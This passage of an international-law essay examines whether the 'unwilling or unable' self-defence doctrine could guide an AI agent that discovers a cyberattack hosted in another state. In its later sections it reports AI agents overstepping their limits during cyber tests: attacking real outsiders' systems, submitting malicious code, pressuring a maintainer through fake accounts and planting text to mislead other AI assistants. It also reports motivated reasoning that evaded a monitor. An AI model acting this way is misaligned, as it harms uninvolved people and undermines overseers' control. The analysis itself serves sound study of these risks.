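| Strikes | What the attacking state said about the host | What the host said | Unwilling-or-unable formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Lebanon, 2023–24 | Responsible for all attacks from its soil | Aggression | No |
| US and UK in Yemen, from January 2024 | Britain did not discuss it | Recognised government blamed the Houthis | At most implied |
| Iran in Pakistan, January 2024 | Respected its sovereignty | Illegal; Iran should have used existing channels | No |
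| Pakistan in Iran, January 2024 | Ignored evidence; had "ungoverned spaces" | Protested, then reconciled | In substance |
| India in Pakistan, May 2025 | Took no step against terrorists | Aggression | In substance, for "unwilling" |
| Israel in Qatar, September 2025 | Harboured terrorists | Violation of sovereignty; Israel later agreed | In substance, for "unwilling" |
| US boat strikes, from September 2025 | Unnamed states unable or unwilling | No host | Yes, then dropped |
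| Pakistan in Afghanistan, February 2026 | Failed to act despite repeated requests | Violation of sovereignty | In substance |
| US in Venezuela, June 2026 | Full partner | Joint operation | Not needed |

The United States was the only government in the table to use the "unwilling or unable" formula outright. It did so about a boat on the high seas, and within weeks it dropped the words and claimed instead to be at war. Pakistan and India used the idea without the phrase, each arguing that a neighbour had received fair warning and done nothing. Supporters of the doctrine can reasonably cite these statements as signs that states feel obliged to explain why the host state's own efforts were not enough.

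The doctrine has little support from host states. Every host with a government in control of the targeted area objected, except Venezuela, which took part. Pakistan and India each used reasoning that they condemned when other states relied on it. The two most powerful states in the table, the United States and Israel, have moved towards arguments that require them to show less about the host than the doctrine does. They argue that the host is responsible for whatever comes from its soil, that it harbours terrorists, or that a war with the group already exists. A weak government can try to answer the charge that it is unwilling or unable by sending its army or accepting help, but it has no comparable answer to a state that says it is at war with a gang.

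## Whether the test could guide an AI system, 2013 to 2026

Until now, government officials have decided whether another state is failing to stop an armed group, and most have had days or weeks to do so. AI could become involved in several ways. An armed group or the responding state could use it as a weapon. A system that had escaped human control could itself be the attacker. Or an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, could discover a threat abroad and be able to act against it. The unwilling-or-unable test would have to guide the AI system only in that last case.

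### Cyberattacks and AI as a weapon

The doctrine was applied to cyberattacks before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Geography of Cyber Conflict*, Deeks (2013) imagines that someone has corrupted the Israeli air force's command centre. It starts sending false coordinates to aircraft, and two jets crash into the Mediterranean. Israel traces the attack to several servers in Turkey and has good evidence that Hezbollah is behind it. Deeks argues that Israel may disable the servers only under the same conditions that would allow it to bomb a Hezbollah cell there.

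Deeks assumes that a cyberattack is an armed attack if its effects resemble those of a military strike. Under the 1907 rules on neutrality, a neutral state need not stop belligerents from using its public telegraph and telephone lines, and she treats internet traffic the same way. In her view, Israel could therefore send its response through Turkey's public networks without breaching Article 2(4), but the article would apply if Israel damaged a server in Turkey.

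Deeks expects the test to be harder to apply online. Armed groups usually operate from one state or a few, because moving fighters is expensive, but they can use servers in many more. The victim state often cannot tell who is attacking it, and sometimes cannot tell from where. It may have to assess a dozen governments at once, most of them unaware that anything is wrong. Albania was responsible for the mines in the Corfu Channel because it knew about them, so a government that does not know about a hijacked server is much harder to hold responsible.

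*Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) applies the doctrine to armed groups that use AI as a weapon. Terranova expects AI to let such groups mount more attacks with fewer people and less money, and defences to lag behind. The least developed countries would be the least able to stop attacks from their own soil. Under the present doctrine, foreign states could then repeatedly use force in those countries, even though their governments had done nothing wrong.

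Terranova makes four recommendations:

- drop "unable" from the test, so that only an unwilling state loses its protection;
- encourage states to show greater ability to deal with such groups;
- regulate AI more strictly;
- invest in defences against AI-enabled attacks.

Terranova thinks the first best balances sovereignty and self-defence. It would make the doctrine similar to the due-diligence rule that Deeks rejected in 2012. That rule protects a weak government but leaves the people under attack to rely on requests, sanctions and their own defences.

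Another reason to narrow the "unable" part may be stronger. Attackers can rent a server in a rich country as easily as in a poor one, so the host will often be a state with a large police force and slow procedures. If AI-enabled attacks are too fast for any state's defences, nearly every state will be unable to stop them in time. "Unable" would then no longer identify unusual cases, and the doctrine would permit force almost anywhere.

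### An AI system as the attacker

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, describe a powerful AI system outside human control as a new class of threat actor. They point to research in which models deceived their overseers and showed signs of being able to copy themselves to rented computers. They warn that such a system would have different motives from the states and groups of people that defence planners think about, and might be impossible to deter.

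Article 51 does not specify who must carry out an armed attack, so it might cover software as well as armed groups. The rest of the doctrine fits software badly. A government can arrest or expel fighters, but a system that copies itself could be running in twenty countries, each counting as a territorial state. Under the Chatham House Principles, a victim state must also show that its force would be effective. Destroying one data centre would achieve little if copies survived elsewhere, so most strikes would fail the necessity requirement before anyone considered what the host state could do.

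A host state may have duties long before a system escapes. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They derive this duty from the right to life, read together with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. They acknowledge that scientists disagree about the size of the risk and that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content.

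If this view is right, a government that let companies develop dangerous systems unchecked would break the law even if it knew of no particular threat. That duty goes well beyond what the World Court required of Albania. But other states could not bomb the companies' data centres on that ground alone, because a breach of duty does not create a right to use force, and failing to regulate a laboratory properly does not amount to an armed attack.

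In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the risk that rivals of the United States would take preventive action if they feared that American AI threatened their survival. Those rivals would worry more about what the American government might do with AI than about a system it could not contain. The unwilling-or-unable doctrine would not justify such action, because no private group would have attacked them or be about to do so.

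### Who would be defending whom?

Suppose a security company in state A runs an AI agent that protects hospital networks. The agent discovers that an armed group is attacking several hospitals through servers in state B. It reports the attack to B's cyber-emergency office and gets no reply for six hours. It has also found a flaw that would let it break into the servers and disable them.

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence for members of the United Nations. The company and its agent are not members, so they have no such right under the Charter, and the unwilling-or-unable test cannot give them one. If A's government orders or controls the operation, A is the one acting. It must then satisfy every condition of self-defence and report to the Security Council, just as it would if an officer had typed the commands.

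If the company acts alone, its break-in is private and very likely a crime in B. B may also be able to apply the doctrine to A, because the agent is a private actor on A's territory that damages property in B. B may fairly ask whether A is willing and able to stop it.

The test might then guide an AI system only by analogy. People who design AI agents need some rule for cases in which an agent could prevent serious harm in a place where someone else is in charge and does nothing. The unwilling-or-unable test covers roughly similar cases, and people have argued about it for two centuries.

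### The hospital servers, factor by factor

Deeks's first factor is to seek consent or cooperation. The agent can write to B's emergency office, but the person on duty there cannot authorise a foreign break-in, and the agent cannot ask on A's behalf because that request has to pass between governments. The agent can also ask the company that owns the servers to cut off the customer, an option that doesn't exist with a rebel camp. A hosting company can do this in minutes without infringing anyone's sovereignty, so breaking in is hardly necessary until the company has refused or failed to respond.

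An agent might assess the nature of the threat better than people, since it can quickly count the affected hospitals and measure how fast the attack is spreading. However, it is badly placed to judge how the attack affects patients. Locking a billing system is not an armed attack under anyone's definition, but shutting down intensive-care monitors comes much closer, and ward staff know best whether they can manage without them.

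The agent has asked B to act, as the third factor requires, but it must also give B a reasonable time to respond. Six hours without a reply at night is weak evidence that B is unwilling or unable to act. The message may be in a spam folder, or B's police may already be watching the servers and may not want to tell a stranger. To skip the request, the agent would need good evidence that an official in B would warn the group, and it is more likely to have only a suspicion.

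B's government controls the building where the servers stand, so its capacity depends on whether its police and courts can get the machines switched off in time. The agent could look for earlier cases in which B seized servers, and for signs that B has a working cybercrime unit. An unanswered email is not evidence for or against B's control or capacity.

Suppose B replies in the seventh hour that its police will seize the servers under a warrant the next morning. The agent must assess the means B proposes, and Deeks advises letting the territorial state try if there is doubt. B's plan may also be better, because the servers could hold evidence about the group or the keys that would unlock the hospitals' files, and disabling the servers from abroad might destroy both.

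A's foreign ministry and police hold the useful records of past dealings with B and know how it responded to earlier requests. The agent may know only the company's own cases. Even if B's record were bad, the agent would still have to ask again.

On these facts the test clearly does not permit the break-in. A could make a respectable case for disabling the servers if two weeks had passed, patients had died, the hosting company had refused to help and B had ignored three requests from A's embassy. But A's ministers would then have had two weeks to decide, so the agent would not need to decide for them.

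The main difficulty with using the test to guide AI is that most of its steps take time, and when there is time for them, there is usually time for people to make the decision. An AI system's own judgement would matter most in an emergency lasting minutes, when it could not complete the steps and would have to rely on the exceptions for urgency. Those exceptions are the least settled part of the test and the easiest to abuse.

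### Judging one's own case, on evidence that others supply

A state that applies the test also judges its own case at first, but it may later have to answer to other states, as Israel did when it expressed regret to Qatar. Such checks are weak, but stronger than those an agent faces. An agent cannot pay for a server it wrongly destroyed or lose an ally, so somebody else has to answer for it. If the company blames the model and the developer blames the company, B may find nobody who accepts responsibility.

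A compensation rule like Blum and Goldberg's would help here. It could make whoever deployed the agent liable for its mistakes, even without proof of carelessness. That would compensate B's citizens but would not improve the agent's judgement.

An agent also gets its evidence through channels that other people control. An attacker who knew that agents disable servers after six hours of silence could stage an attack on a hospital from a competitor's machines, block the messages to B and wait for an agent to disable the machines. In Deeks's example, Israel can compare the digital trail with what its spies know about Hezbollah, but a company's agent may have only the trail.

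A false statement about where an AI agent is operating can undermine everything it goes on to do, even if nobody is lying. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reported four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outsiders' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Such cases seem to be rare, since the company later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

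### How many interventions would hit the wrong target?

Even an accurate agent would make many mistakes if the cases that justify action are rare. A case justifies action if four conditions hold: the group has committed an armed attack, the agent has found the right servers, B will not or cannot act, and nothing short of a break-in would work. Nobody has measured the real figures, but suppose, for illustration, that 1 suspicious case in 1,000 meets all four conditions. Suppose also that the agent recognises 95% of those cases and wrongly concludes that it may act in 1% of the others.

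Of 100,000 cases, 100 are real, and the agent acts in 95 of those. It also acts in 999 (1%) of the other 99,900. About 91% of its 1,094 interventions are therefore wrong.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rarity of real cases and the assumed rate of false alarms, as the table shows. All the figures assume that the agent recognises 95% of real cases.

| Real cases | False alarms among the other cases | Interventions that are wrong |
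|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 9% |

In the hospital case, the hospitals are under attack and the agent is not searching through harmless traffic, so a defender of the agent could argue that the case belongs in the bottom row. That argument is less convincing on the other conditions, because a few hours of silence from B will usually have an innocent explanation and the hosting company will usually be able to help.

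The first row has between ten and eleven wrong interventions for each right one. Accepting those errors might be justified if a right intervention saves lives and a wrong one takes a website offline for an afternoon. But the agent cannot be sure what else a server does, and the server could be running a hospital in B. The people who gain would also mostly live in A, while those harmed by the mistakes would live in B and would have had no say. Bethlehem's "reasonable and objective basis" requires a high degree of confidence, and a 9% chance of being right is far too low to meet it.

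A second check that was as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes would leave about 90 right interventions and 10 wrong ones, reducing the share of errors from 91% to 10%. A telephone call to an official in B could be such a check. A second copy of the same model would be a poor one, because it would probably accept forged logs that the first copy had accepted.

States face the same risk of error, and nobody knows how often they have wrongly judged a neighbour unwilling or unable to act against an armed group. But each government makes few such decisions, and different governments make different mistakes, while a widely used AI model could make the same mistake in thousands of places at once.

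### What a British test showed about agents' judgement

The accuracy figures above seem too high, judging by an incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was giving AI agents a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such action by the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5, in nine of 43 runs.

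In the worst of these incidents, Mythos 5 tried to reach its target through software written by an outsider. It submitted malicious code to the project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and planted text meant to trick other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

The agent was trying to solve a puzzle, not defending anyone, so the incident is only indirect evidence about the hospital case. But it depended on whether the agent judged the target to be legitimate or an outsider's property, and any such test requires that judgement. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied how the model made it. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. The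 researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation.

After about four such additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would do harm and was outside its task, but it kept attacking. With 16 additions it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they tested this way often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. An agent that can explain the rule correctly may therefore still break it during a task.

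Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models made, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which would have made the attack acceptable. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI agent planted by the testers, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training to complete tasks caused it, but they describe their evidence for the cause as indirect.

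This is a problem for the six factors. They may well constrain an honest official, but an agent that leans towards finishing its task could go through all six and find, each time, that B was unable to act. Its written analysis would look like a careful legal opinion. Järviniemi and colleagues report a similar problem with a monitor that Anthropic used to look for misconduct. The monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning seemed to justify what it did.

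In a second experiment, the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six ranged from zero to 8%, and Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, was at 0.3%.

That improvement may be real, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, so they might behave worse without that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. All this evidence comes from cybersecurity challenges with safety filters switched off. Agents may well become reliable enough that the objection about judgement no longer applies, but they would still have no right to act in B, and B would still need somebody to hold responsible.

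### What is worth keeping

The best argument for letting the agent act is that waiting can kill people. If the attack has shut down ventilators and nobody in either government answers the phone, a rule that always requires a human decision will harm patients who had no part in making it. Supporters of the doctrine have made the same argument about shells since 1837. It is a good argument, and the arithmetic above does not refute it when the evidence really is overwhelming.

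Much of the delay comes from steps that an agent could speed up, however. It can ask the host to act within seconds, in the right language, and can send the same evidence to B's police, the hosting company and A's own authorities. The request and capacity factors could therefore survive as duties to notify and refer. In the hospital case, the agent would do the following:

1. Help the hospitals cut off the affected machines and block traffic from the servers, which it can do without touching anything in B.
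2. Send the evidence to the hosting company and to B's authorities, and ask them to act.
3. Tell A's authorities what it has found, how sure it is and who has not replied.
4. Record what it learns about B's ability to act, so that an official can assess it.
5. Leave the servers in B alone unless A's government, having made its own decision, lawfully orders it to disable them.

These steps use the test as a checklist for informing people and drop the part that gives permission. The agent's bias then matters less, because officials in two countries and a hosting company can all correct it before anyone breaks into anything.

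To save time, A could authorise the agent in advance to disable servers whenever a host had been silent for, say, an hour. A human would then formally have made the decision. But A would be declaring B unable before the attack began and before anyone had asked B for anything, which defeats the purpose of the factors.

### What developers tell their models about other people's territory

Developers' published rules for their models are similar but more general. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) recommends limiting the damage from a model's errors by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and "staying within bounds". It says the model should follow developers' and users' instructions except in certain categories that require it to refuse or to answer in a safer way. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds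 that agents are expected to fill in details missing from their instructions, "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

It is hard to treat breaking into a foreign server as a detail the hospitals left out of their instructions by oversight. If the security company expressly told the agent to do it, the ranking of instructions would establish that the company was entitled to direct the agent, but not that it was entitled to damage property in B.

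Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* has a similar role in that company's training, and Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude. The company also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it, as the July incident confirmed. Anthropic wrote the document for its general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A government might well want a specialised model for military cyber operations, so the public rules could be least informative about the systems most likely to face this decision.

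Patell and Guest propose that American developers add respect for sovereignty to such documents and train models to follow it. They want the United States to reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they note that it has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, a joint statement with China. A modest version would signal American intentions, even if people could get around it fairly easily. In the ambitious version, every American system would reliably refuse to help violate another state's sovereignty, but they doubt that anyone can yet build that, or that it would necessarily be desirable.

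Telling an AI model to respect sovereignty "as the Charter does" would rule out destroying a state that has attacked nobody, because no reading of the Charter permits that. The wording matters much more for smaller operations, where the instruction would also have to specify which reading of Article 51 to apply.

Under the American reading, the AI system could help disable the servers once B had proved unwilling or unable to act. This would do little to reassure weak states. Under the reading that Mexico and the African Union defend, the system would have to refuse unless B consented, the Security Council authorised the operation or the group's attack was attributable to a state. That would reassure weak states much more, but it would also have barred American models from helping with the campaign against ISIS in Syria, and the US government is unlikely to accept it.

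If the specification left the matter open, the model would fall back on what it had learned about the law in training. Many texts on this subject repeat one another's counts of supporting states, so the model could easily be more confident than the evidence justifies. A developer could instead tell the model to leave the legal question to the responsible government and check only that an official with the necessary authority had decided it. The model would then no longer judge whether B was unable, and it would help with the operation whenever that official's government accepted the doctrine, however many other states rejected it.
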